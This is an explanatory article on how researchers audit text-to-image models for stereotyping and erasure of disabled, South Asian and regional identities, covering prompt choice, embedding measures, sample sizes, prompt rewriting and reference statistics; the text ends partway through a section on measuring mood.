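# Measuring stereotyping and erasure in AI-generated images: audits of disability, South Asian and regional identities

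## What these audits measure

Text-to-image AI models generate a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E, Midjourney and Google's Imagen are among the best known. To study how a model depicts a group of people, researchers usually run an audit, in which they generate many images from chosen prompts and examine how the group is portrayed. An audit with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring method, which anyone can repeat on another model, is called a benchmark.

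Early audits of text-to-image models focused mostly on gender and race. Disability received far less attention, as Tian, Fan and colleagues note in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). Work on South Asia also came late. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues describe theirs as the first empirical study of these models in the region. For any group, auditors mostly look for stereotyping and erasure. Stereotyping means showing a group through a few features so often that those features come to stand for everyone in it. Erasure means that a group is missing from images where it could appear, or that it is left out or replaced by another group even when the prompt names it. Both terms have more precise definitions, and auditors who use different ones can disagree about the same images.

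### How a prompt becomes a picture

Image generation happens in two stages. First, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists. Then the image model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the embeddings, until only a picture remains. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so a single prompt can yield a hundred different images. Some products add a stage before these two. DALL·E 3, for example, uses ChatGPT to rewrite the user's prompt, so the image model may never receive the words the auditor typed.

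Developers have used increasingly large language models as text encoders. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested how much of that extra power the image model uses. They averaged each word's embeddings across unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position, which kept the word's meaning and position but removed the influence of the rest of the prompt. Three recent models made pictures from these averaged embeddings that an AI judge rated about as highly as those made from the normal ones. The test prompts dealt largely with everyday scenes, counts, colours and positions, so it is a guess that the result extends to social groups. But with a prompt as short as "photo of a deaf person", the picture probably depends heavily on what the image model learned to draw for the word "deaf".

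Image models learn to depict people from a huge collection of web images, each paired with the text that came with it, often the alt text that websites attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Developers add noise to the images and gradually adjust the model until it can remove the noise using the caption as a guide. Nobody writes a rule for what a deaf person looks like, so the model's default depiction, meaning what it shows when the prompt gives no further detail, comes from the photographs that happened to have "deaf" in the caption.

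In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used AI classifiers to label nearly 200 million depictions of people in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. About 28% were labelled "white", roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and the classifier found no clear sign of ethnicity in more than half. The topics most strongly tied to South Asian men were kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood and Islam. The topics for white people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which aren't specific to any group.

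The researchers then tested whether the training data predict the generated images. For a large set of social categories, many of them occupations, they compared the share of women in training images whose captions used the word with the share of women in the images Stable Diffusion generated for that word. A linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions pair those categories with non-white people, and the study did not cover disability. The link between training data and generated images is therefore well supported for gender. Extending it to disability and South Asian identities is an inference, though it would be odd if the link held only for gender.

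Caption writers also leave out what they take for granted. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that 68% of training examples of female mechanics had a caption that mentioned gender, against 30% for male mechanics. If people caption disability the same way, a photo of a deaf accountant at her desk is captioned "accountant", and the captions that mention disability belong to photos taken to show it. That would partly explain why models so readily draw a wheelchair for "disabled".

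### Embeddings as a measuring device

Auditors use embeddings too. The usual source is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to place an image and its caption close together in one embedding space. With CLIP an auditor can compare two images, or an image and a phrase, without a human looking at either. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction:

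cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an image from the prompt "photo of a person with a disability" has the embedding (3, 4), an image of a wheelchair user has (4, 3), and an image of someone using sign language has (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity between the disability image and the wheelchair image is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. Between the disability image and the sign language image, it is (3×5 + 4×0)/(5×5) = 15/25 = 0.6. An auditor would read this as a sign that the model represents disability as closer to wheelchair use than to deafness.

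Tian and colleagues warn that CLIP embeddings also reflect colour, lighting and background, so two images can score as similar because both are dim and grey. Another problem is that CLIP learned from the same sort of web data as the models under test. Girrbach and colleagues found that gender bias in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M follows the imbalances of that dataset about as closely as Stable Diffusion's does. CLIP may therefore share the biases that auditors use it to measure.

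### Two meanings of stereotyping

One definition comes from economists. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, treat a stereotype as an error of weighting: when people think about a group, they give too much weight to the types that are more common in it than in some comparison group. How representative a type is depends on a likelihood ratio:

Pr(type | group) / Pr(type | comparison group)

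About 10% of Irish people have red hair. If, for illustration, 2% of the comparison population has it, the ratio for red hair is 10/2 = 5, and the ratio for all other colours together is 90/98, or about 0.9. Red hair is by far the most distinctive option, so a red-headed Irishman comes to mind first, although about 90% of Irish people have hair of another colour.

The comparison group matters as much as the group itself. If 10% of the comparison group also have red hair, the ratio drops to 1 and red hair no longer distinguishes the two groups. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the lab with groups of everyday objects. When they kept one group the same and changed the comparison group, participants' estimates shifted towards whatever the new comparison made distinctive.

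*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) applies this theory of human memory to text-to-image models. It argues that the models over-weight highly diagnostic features such as wheelchairs. Whatever happens inside the model, an auditor can use the theory to decide what to count: how often the feature appears in images of the group, how often it appears in images of other people, and how common it is among the group's real members. Without the last figure, an auditor can't distinguish over-weighting from accurate depiction. The proportions an auditor compares against are called the reference distribution, and many arguments about audits are really about which one to use.

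A stereotype in this sense can be inoffensive and even true, such as "The Dutch are tall." Psychologists take a different approach and study what people think of a group's character. Susan Fiske and her colleagues set out the stereotype content model in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002), which places groups on two dimensions, warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they seem) and competence (how capable they seem). Many groups rate high on one and low on the other. Each combination goes with an emotion: pity for high warmth and low competence, envy for the reverse, admiration for high ratings on both, and contempt for low ratings on both.

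Disabled people are usually stereotyped as warm but incompetent, and so as objects of pity. Wu and Fiske (2019) report this result from surveys in 15 countries, including India, in *Disability's Incompetent-but-Warm Stereotype Guides Selective Empathy*. The pattern does not hold for every disability. Research reviewed by Tian and colleagues found that people with psychotic conditions are often seen as hostile as well as incompetent.

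The two definitions can give opposite results for the same set of images. If ninety-five of a hundred images of disabled people showed wheelchair racers crossing a finishing line, the set would be highly stereotyped under the over-weighting definition, yet the racers would probably rate well on competence. A hundred images of people with every kind of disability and aid, all looking helpless, would have no dominant object but very low competence ratings. The claim "the model stereotypes disabled people" could describe either set.

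### Three forms of erasure

Stereotyping and erasure are both representational harms, which lie in how a system portrays people. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), one of several taxonomies of these harms, defines three main types for language systems. Stereotyping presents a group's members as alike and different from outsiders, and treats some characteristic as the mark of a genuine member. Demeaning disempowers a group by marking it as different, without defining who counts as a genuine member. Erasure makes a social hierarchy look simpler, or the groups in it more alike, than they are. These types carry over to images reasonably well. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of text-to-image failures in the Global South, sorted its examples into the same three types and found erasure most often.

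Erasure in images is useful to split further because its forms need different tests. A group may be absent from the images produced by an unmarked prompt, one that names no identity. Qadri and colleagues give the example of "A photo of a house of worship", for which the models produced Christian, American-looking churches. Auditors have to look for absence across a whole set of images rather than in a single image, and to call it erasure they have to say how many mosques and temples the set should have included. People make similar omissions. Wu and Fiske report that when psychologists asked for the relevant groups in a society, only about a third of the samples listed disabled people.

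A model can also fail when the prompt does name the subject. "Heer Ranjha" is a famous love story from rural Punjab, but the images Qadri and colleagues got for it showed a man who looked like a monarch, without Heer. This kind of failure is easier to judge because any competent picture of the subject must include certain features, such as both lovers.

The remaining form is replacement by a more dominant group. The prompt "Bangladeshi Language Day" returned images with Hindi text, one of many cases in which India stood in for South Asia. Replacement also happens within countries. *Going PLACES* reports that a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, said the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" gave only North Indian ceremonies. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) reserves the word "erasure" for replacement and treats plain absence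 as a separate kind of omission. Replacement is the easiest form to miss. Anyone who labels the language-day image "South Asian people at a festival" will record a success, and only a person or program that can tell Hindi from Bengali will notice the problem.

Erasure and stereotyping also produce each other. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) describes a cycle in which omitting a group's variety leaves a stereotype, which then displaces that variety. Both harms are visible mainly across many outputs, so audits need many images.

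### The chain every audit follows

However elaborate the audit, it runs through the same steps:

1. Concept: decide what will count as stereotyping or erasure.
2. Prompts: choose the words to give the model.
3. Images: choose the models and settings, and how many pictures to generate.
4. Labels or scores: turn each picture into data, by human eye or by machine.
5. Comparison: set the result against another group, another model or the real world.
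6. Conclusion: say what the difference means.

Every step of an audit involves a choice that can change the result. An early difficulty is that auditors cannot observe the concept directly, so they have to infer it from things they can see. A measure's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the intended concept. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, found that researchers often leave "representation" undefined. Some then measure it as lack of bias, some as similarity to a place and some as imbalance, so their results describe different things under the same name.

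An audit's prompts determine its scope. For an experiment that compared images by cosine similarity, Tian and colleagues chose mobility impairment, blindness and deafness because these have visible markers, and left out chronic illness because it has none. This is sensible for a method that compares images, but it means the similarity scores cover only visible disabilities. A separate experiment, with its own prompts, included mental disorders and measured how positive or negative the images looked. The number of images also matters, because a result based on only a handful may be due to the random starting noise.

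The labels used in these audits are often subjective. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label perceived gender and ethnicity in 648 images. Their agreement on ethnicity, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the classifier and the human labelers was almost the same, at 0.64. Middle Eastern versus South Asian was among the distinctions the two people disagreed on more often, which is a problem for any audit of South Asian identities that depends on such labels.

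The clearest demonstration that an audit's result depends on its comparison comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance of 62 occupations in its training data. They measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the generated images and in the training images, then subtracted the second figure from the first. Compared with training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, the model exaggerated the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. When they used only training images whose captions resembled their prompts and contained no gender words, the figure fell to 4.35 points. The generated images were the same in both calculations, so the drop of about two thirds came from changing the training images used for comparison.

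Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects in the world, such as what people come to believe about a group. An audit's prompts, images and labels record the behaviour. Showing that the images change beliefs requires evidence from the people who see them.

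## Choosing prompts, models and the number of images

The wording of the prompts determines what an audit can measure. Auditors use unmarked prompts, which name no group ("photo of a person"), generic prompts, which name a broad group ("photo of a person with a disability"), and specific prompts, which name a narrower one ("photo of a deaf person").

### What each kind of prompt reveals

Unmarked prompts, which specify no identity, show whom a model draws by default. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion with neutral prompts for 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a [job]". A classifier labelled 59.1% of the 8,000 images as white and 0.7% as Indian, though India has more than a sixth of the world's people. These figures don't show how the models would draw an Indian scientist on request.

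Generic prompts show which members of a group a model uses to represent the whole. Tian and colleagues kept theirs minimal because adding an occupation would have steered the model towards a particular context and might have hidden what it depicts by default. They then generated images from prompts for specific disabilities to see which disability the generic images resembled.

Specific prompts also test whether a model can depict the narrower group. If "photo of a person with a disability" never produces a deaf person but "photo of a deaf person" produces someone signing, the model can depict deafness but doesn't do so unless asked. If the specific prompt also fails, users can't fix the problem by asking more precisely. The same comparison works for "a wedding in India" and "a wedding in Karnataka".

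### How BiasIG builds its prompts

In *BiasIG* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues combine two kinds of prompt in a benchmark of 47,040 prompts. "Implicit" prompts give only one trait that a person acquires in life, as in "a nurse", while "explicit" prompts add an identity, as in "a male nurse". The traits are 179 occupations, 11 sets of social relations and 12 pairs of opposites, such as rich and poor.

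BiasIG covers two sexes, three age bands and four races: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. It does not cover disability, nationality, caste or regions within a country. It can therefore detect when a model draws a white nurse in response to a prompt for a South Asian one, but it does not distinguish a Tamil nurse from a Punjabi nurse.

For explicit prompts, the score is the share of images that match the requested identity. For implicit prompts, the score compares the proportions in the images, p, with a reference distribution, q:

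S = (cos(p, q) + 1) / 2

This formula can give a high score to unbalanced images. If the reference is half women and half men, and the model draws only men, then p = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity is about 0.71 and the score is about 0.85, or 85 on the benchmark's scale of 100. The eight models that Luo and colleagues tested scored between 82 and 89 overall. Those scores average over sex, age and race, so they can't be converted into a single proportion, but a score in the eighties isn't evidence of balance.

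The pairs of opposites also help distinguish a general skew from an association between race and value. A model with a general skew draws too many white people for both "rich" and "poor", while one that associates race with value draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". All eight models leaned towards the second pattern.

### Adding a setting, an activity, an age or a gender

An auditor who changes one element of a prompt at a time can see its effect. INCLUDE-BENCH, for instance, varies impairment, identity and setting or activity separately. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) varied the setting for 92 occupations. They prompted four models for each occupation with no setting, a fitting setting and an unrelated one, generating 66,240 images. The scenery and camera framing changed most. Gender often changed little. For example, dancers were women in 98–100% of each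 model's images across the three conditions.

The portrayal of disability seems to depend more on the setting. Ertman (2025), in *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, asked DALL·E 3 for 50 images from each of four prompts. "Person with a disability" produced a wide range of disabilities, but 70% of the images for "patient with a disability" showed a physical disability. "Doctor with a disability" produced a disabled doctor 92% of the time, and 94% of those doctors had a physical disability. When Ertman asked for a disabled doctor and a patient without a disability, 64% of the images showed a doctor without a disability, and the model often made the patient disabled instead. Prompting only for a "person with a disability" could not have revealed this reversal.

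Naming one identity in a prompt can also change how often another appears. With SDXL Turbo, Luo and colleagues found that 51% of images for "tennis player" showed women. Adding "South Asian" cut the share to 22%. They describe the other groups as balanced, but adding "East Asian" also lowered the share, to 35%.

An audit cannot measure a model's default for any detail that the prompt specifies. For example, the prompt "an elderly disabled person" can show how models portray older disabled people, but not how old they make disabled people look when the prompt does not mention age.

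### How wording changes the question

An auditor testing whether a model draws disabled people mostly as men can use the prompt "a person with a disability" but not "a disabled man", which fixes the gender. The choice between "disabled person" and "person with a disability" also matters, because web captions may pair the two phrases with different photographs, and disabled people differ over which they prefer. Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025), in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, avoided imposing a term by having 21 participants write prompts in their preferred language.

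Near-synonyms in prompts can produce very different images, so an audit's findings can depend on which term it uses. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted the images in INCLUDE-BENCH into ten clusters by appearance, and wheelchairs dominated two of them. "Disabled" prompts produced 43% and 38% of the images in those two clusters, while "impaired" prompts produced 8% and 9%. Each term accounts for about an eighth of the whole set, so roughly three quarters of the "disabled" images fell in a wheelchair cluster, compared with about 15% of the "impaired" images.

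It is harder to say how common such effects are. Gupta and Brown used five phrasings for each occupation and generated 20 images per phrasing. The standard deviation of the share of men across phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. Some of this variation is due to chance. If a model showed men and women equally often in an occupation, the share of men in independent batches of 20 images would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

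Kolli and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with 93.3% of the associations between an occupation and a visual label showing no statistically significant change when the wording or setting changed. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because the average label appeared in only about 1% of images, and a test with ten images per prompt has little chance of detecting a change in something so rare. Camera labels, which were much more common, were stable only 65% of the time. The gender results are more convincing because those labels were both common and stable.

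Handwritten prompt lists will miss some wordings. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a language model to search for readable prompts that bring out as much bias as possible, and reports that subtle modifiers can amplify it dramatically. This kind of search finds a model's worst behaviour but doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

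### How many images are enough

Suppose an auditor generates 50 images of "a disabled man" and 49 show a wheelchair. The observed share is 98%, but another 50 images would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The textbook formula gives 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible at the upper end, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval for shares near 0% or 100%:

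(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Putting in p = 0.98 and n = 50 gives

(1.0184 ± 0.0546) / 1.0768

or about 89.5% to 99.6%. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true rate. At the lower end of this one, about one image in ten has no wheelchair. At the upper end it is fewer than one in 200. Fifty images are plenty to establish that wheelchairs dominate, but not to tell a model that occasionally shows something else from one that almost never does.

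Shares near 50% are less certain. Ertman found that 64% of images showed a doctor without a disability, and the Wilson interval for that share is about 50% to 76%. When images split evenly, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 images and 10 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

BiasIG uses only eight images per prompt. Luo and colleagues report that even one image per prompt gives nearly the same overall scores, which is plausible because chance differences average out over thousands of prompts. But eight images give only a rough estimate for a single prompt. If all eight images of a nurse show women, the confidence interval for the share of women still runs from 68% to 100%.

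These intervals cover only the randomness of the starting noise. With 5,000 images of "a disabled man", an auditor could pin down the wheelchair rate for that phrase to within half a point, and would know nothing more about "a person with a disability". To generalise across wordings, the auditor has to sample wordings. Survey statisticians have a formula for the problem. If each phrasing supplies m images, and images from the same phrasing resemble each other with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

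1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 images from each of five phrasings and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 100 images carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Ten images from each of ten phrasings would carry about as much as 53. For the same total number of images, using more phrasings usually gives more information than generating more images from each.

### When the service rewrites the prompt

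All of this assumes that the image model receives the auditor's prompt unchanged, which many commercial services don't guarantee. OpenAI's developer documentation says that, with its image generation tool, the main language model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The service returns the revised text in a field called "revised_prompt". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same feature in the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts.

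Two auditors who report testing the same image model could also have tested different systems if they used different interfaces. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes one interface in which a developer names the image model directly, and another in which a general-purpose language model calls the image generator as a tool.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected rewritten prompts from three services for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. In one case, DALL·E 3 expanded "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Counting ethnicities in the resulting picture would have measured the effect of the rewriting rather than how the image model depicts "a family". In another case, rewriting added the Nile and the pyramids to a prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt.

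To separate the rewriter's effect from the image model's, the researchers gave both original and rewritten prompts to two open models that do no rewriting. For Australia, the rewritten prompts introduced the outback and kangaroos. For India, the stereotypes came from both stages. The image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds, rangoli (patterns made on the ground) and the Taj Mahal. Because each image model received both versions of the same prompt, the main experiment is good evidence that rewriting caused the added stereotypes, though it covered only four English-speaking contexts and one rewriter.

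Prompt rewriting might also explain why studies of disability disagree. Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, found that several popular models mostly drew disabled people as old, sad and in manual wheelchairs. Tian and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's generic images most resembled its images of mobility impairment, yet Ertman got a wide range of disabilities from the same service. OpenAI has acknowledged taking steps to diversify DALL·E 3's portrayals when a prompt doesn't fully specify the group, so the rewriter may have added different disabilities to Ertman's prompts. The studies also used different measures, so only the rewritten prompts could show whether rewriting caused the disagreement.

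Services also refuse some prompts, which leaves fewer images to analyze. In tests by Urman and colleagues, DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about mainland China, compared with less than 17% of those about English-speaking contexts.

An audit of a commercial product therefore tests the whole service, which is appropriate for studying what users see. To draw conclusions about the image model itself, auditors need the rewritten prompts, which companies can stop providing. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI, but around March 2026 its service began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

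### Why audits age

Researchers can download an open model such as SDXL, fix the random seeds and settings, and run the same test years later. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) points out that closed services hide their settings and any text they add to prompts, and may change both without users knowing. Providers can also withdraw closed models. When Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026, existing deployments stopped working, so nobody can repeat a DALL·E 3 audit on Microsoft's service.

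*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that, over 13 months, providers retired two of the audited language models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias under study persisted in the successors, although it took different forms. An old finding may therefore still be true, but researchers have to test the new model to know.

Published image audits mostly cover models that developers have since replaced:

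| Audit | Models | Images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | SDXL, DALL·E 3 | 100 |
| Ertman | DALL·E 3 | 50 |
| Gupta and Brown | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium; a few images from GPT-image-1 | 20 |
| Lichtenberg and colleagues | 15 open models; Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini | 20 |
| Kolli and colleagues | FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image | 10 |
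| Luo and colleagues | Eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | 8 |
| Urman and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Imagen 4, GPT-Image-1.5 | 1 |

OpenAI has published the *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, but the newest OpenAI model in these audits is GPT-Image-1.5, and the newest in the disability audits is GPT-Image-1-mini.

Bias can increase or decrease between model versions, so results from an older model may not hold for a newer one. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men across all occupations rose from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in 3 Medium. Individual occupations could move the other way, as with pilots, who were 80–88% male in the earlier models and 98% male in the latest.

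A faster version of the same model can behave differently. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of models and accelerated replacements. The replacements changed details that the prompt left open, such as colour, and the size of the colour shift varied more than fivefold between pairs. Luo and colleagues found a related effect in images of people, where three accelerated versions of SDXL all scored worse than the original on both implicit and explicit prompts.

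## Counting visible features, and who labels them

The simplest way to turn images into data is to ask the same few questions about every picture and count the answers. Tevissen did this in an early study of disability with two prompts, "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3 each produced 50 images per prompt, while SDXL Turbo, which is small enough to run on a laptop, produced 2,000.

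Human annotators then answered five questions about each image: whether the person was physically impaired, whether they were in a wheelchair, whether the wheelchair was manual, whether they looked older than 40, and whether they looked sad. They could also answer "hard to say", which they mostly did when the person had their back turned or the model had distorted the face.

| Model | Prompt | Wheelchair | Manual wheelchair | Over 40 | Sad | Mood hard to say |
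|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | man | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 0% |
| SDXL Turbo | woman | 99.9% | 99.9% | 61.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | man | 98% | 98% | 92% | 62% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | woman | 98% | 94% | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| Midjourney | man | 100% | 100% | 70% | 78% | 22% |
| Midjourney | woman | 100% | 100% | 54% | 78% | 22% |
| DALL·E 3 | man | 98% | 98% | 16% | 0% | 2% |
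| DALL·E 3 | woman | 100% | 96% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Every model showed nearly every disabled person in a wheelchair. Among 4,300 images, Tevissen noted only one exception, which came from DALL·E 3.

DALL·E 3 showed the opposite pattern from the other models on age and mood. Most of the disabled people in its images looked young, none looked sad, and some had exaggerated muscles. Tevissen suspects that hidden additions to the prompts caused this, and asks whether replacing one bias with another solves anything.

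Tevissen describes the other models' images as sad, but the annotators judged 90.5% of the disabled women generated by SDXL Turbo not to be sad. Those 2,000 images make up almost half of the dataset.

The sadness figures are also less reliable than they look. For Stable Diffusion 3's disabled men, annotators answered "sad" for 62%, "not sad" for 8% and "hard to say" for 30%, so the true share could be anywhere from 62% to 92%. The annotators never chose "hard to say" for mood in 4,000 images from SDXL Turbo, which is odd for a small, fast model. They may have used the option differently for different models, but Tevissen doesn't report how many people labelled each image or how often they agreed, so we can't check. Two of the Midjourney results also don't add up to 100%. These problems matter much less for the wheelchair figures, because wheelchairs are easy to recognise.

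### Letting a machine list the objects

A fixed list of questions finds only what the auditor thought to ask about. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, took a more open approach. They ran every image through an object detector, an AI model that names the things in a picture and marks where each one is. They call the names "concepts", and these include objects, body parts and words such as "young" or "boy". The frequency of a concept c is then a simple proportion:

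P(c) = number of images containing c / (N × K)

Here N is the number of prompts and K is the number of images per prompt. The researchers also counted how often two concepts appeared in the same image. To measure how much each concept's frequency varied between prompts, they divided the standard deviation of its frequency across prompts by the average. A high ratio means that the concept appears mainly in images for particular prompts. If wheelchairs appeared in every image for one of six prompts and in none for the other five, the average would be 0.17, the standard deviation 0.37 and the ratio about 2.2. A concept such as "person", which appears in almost every image, would have a ratio near zero.

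Their disability case study used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images for each of six prompts, which asked for a person with a disability, bipolar disorder, a chronic illness, cerebral palsy, a limb difference or hearing loss. The detector was Florence-2. Nearly all the images of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair, which matches what Tevissen's annotators found in other models.

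The other prompts produced features that researchers would not have thought to put on a questionnaire. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced images of young boys, and "chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. "A limb difference" produced people in shorts, apparently to display the limb, and the detector repeatedly found sticks in these images. Because the detector marks each object's location, the researchers could inspect the sticks, which looked like tree branches. They guess that these were badly rendered crutches.

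This example also shows a weakness of the method. Counting crutches would have missed those images, and a count of sticks can't be interpreted until someone looks at the images.

The results also depend on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on the same images of people jogging and running. One, DETR, can label only the 80 kinds of object in its training set, which includes "chair" but not "wheelchair", so it can't be used to count wheelchairs. Two others returned different concepts from identical captions. The researchers preferred Florence-2 partly because it found the most distinct concepts, but that comparison didn't test whether the concepts were really in the images, so a detector that reports objects that aren't there would also do well.

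Even a simple count can change when someone else repeats it. The same team tried to reproduce an earlier study of gender in images of professions and found 19.6% women, compared with the 31.6% originally reported. They attribute the difference to the many images that contained no detectable person. They had used a machine labeller, an AI model that answers questions about an image, and had asked it "What is this person's gender?", which assumes that the image shows a person.

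### What number to expect

DALL·E 3 drew a wheelchair in 49 of its 50 images of "a disabled man". Whether 49 is too many depends on the reference distribution auditors compare it with. They can use actual rates in the population, equal shares for each category, the results of a prompt that doesn't mention the identity, or the wishes of the people depicted.

The Government of Canada reports that in 2017, 5% of disabled men aged 15 to 64 needed a wheelchair, walker or scooter, as did 18% of those aged 65 or over. For disabled women, the figures were 7% and 32%. Fifty images of disabled men that matched these rates would show two or three with one of these aids if all the men were under 65, and nine if they were all older. The number in wheelchairs would be lower, because the statistic includes walkers and scooters. DALL·E 3 drew more than five times the number expected for older men.

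Global figures are similar. Watanabe (2023), in *WHO Launches New Wheelchair Provision Guidelines*, gives the World Health Organization's estimate that 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, need a wheelchair. Tevissen cites a WHO figure that about 15% of people have a disability, which would mean that roughly 7% of disabled people need a wheelchair.

These percentages depend on how disability is defined. Statistics Canada's *Reports on Disability and Accessibility in Canada* explains that measured rates vary with the survey's questions, method and coverage, and that newer definitions give more recognition to cognitive and mental health conditions. If 1% of a population needs a wheelchair, those people are 10% of the disabled population when the definition covers one person in ten, but 5% when it covers one in five.

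Population figures support Tevissen's finding on wheelchairs, but they cause trouble for the finding on age. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Disability, Ageing and Carers, Australia* (2024), 52.3% of Australians aged 65 and over had a disability in 2022, compared with 15.0% of younger people. People aged 65 and over were 17.1% of the population, so their share of all disabled Australians was

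(0.171 × 0.523) / (0.171 × 0.523 + 0.829 × 0.150) ≈ 0.42

If 42% of disabled Australians are at least 65, the share over 40 must be higher. Midjourney's figures of 54% for women and 70% for men could therefore be about right for Australia, while DALL·E 3's 16% is too low. A country with a younger population would have a lower share, but Tevissen never made the comparison needed to show that the models make disabled people look too old.

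Another option is to expect every category equally often. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, in *Australian Bureau of Statistics – Survey of Disability, Ageing and Carers*, lists six disability groups used in this official survey. Equal shares would give each group about eight of the 50 images. If only the images of physical disability showed wheelchairs, an auditor would expect wheelchairs in about eight images at most. But this number depends on how the auditor defines the categories. With two categories, "wheelchair" and "no wheelchair", equal shares would require wheelchairs in 25 images, far above any official rate.

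An auditor can also remove the word "disabled" from the prompt and compare the results. At the global rate of 1%, a realistic set of 50 images of "a man" would usually contain one wheelchair or none, and an auditor would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing any. Adding "disabled" should raise the rate to about 7%, based on the global figures, because disabled people are more likely to need wheelchairs. If a model drew wheelchairs for 1% of men and 98% of disabled men, its rate for disabled men would be about 14 times too high.

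The unmarked prompt is most useful for features that no official survey measures, such as looking sad. In SDXL Turbo's images of disabled men, the man looked sad 52.3% of the time. Without images of "a man" from the same model, nobody can tell how much of that comes from the word "disabled" and how much from a general tendency to draw unsmiling men.

Finally, auditors can ask disabled people what they would like to see. If a panel wanted wheelchairs in a third of the images because wheelchair users so rarely appear in the media, the target would be about 17 out of 50, and a set that matched the Canadian statistics would have too few. A panel might instead decline to name a number and care more about what the wheelchair users are doing.

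| Reference | Wheelchairs expected in 50 images of "a disabled man" |
|---|---|
| Canadian disabled men under 65 | At most 2 or 3 |
| Canadian disabled men 65 and over | At most 9 |
| Equal shares of six disability groups | About 8 |
| Equal shares of "wheelchair" and "no wheelchair" | 25 |
| Same rate as a realistic set for "a man" | 0 or 1 |
| Imagined panel that asks for a third | About 17 |

DALL·E 3's 49 is far above all of these reference figures, so the wheelchair finding holds whichever one an auditor uses. Few findings show so large a gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the share of women in their images of professions with US labour statistics, and acknowledge that this choice privileges one country's workforce.

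### Two ways to measure mood

Mood has no agreed reference, and labellers don't agree on how to recognise it. Tian and colleagues measured it in two ways and got opposite results. They used images of people with bipolar disorder, depression or anxiety disorders, with 100 images per condition from each of SDXL and DALL·E 3.

In the automatic method, a machine labeller called BLIP gave one-word answers to questions about the atmosphere of the scene, the overall mood and the emotion in the person's face or body language. A second model, trained on tweets, then classified each word as negative, neutral or positive.

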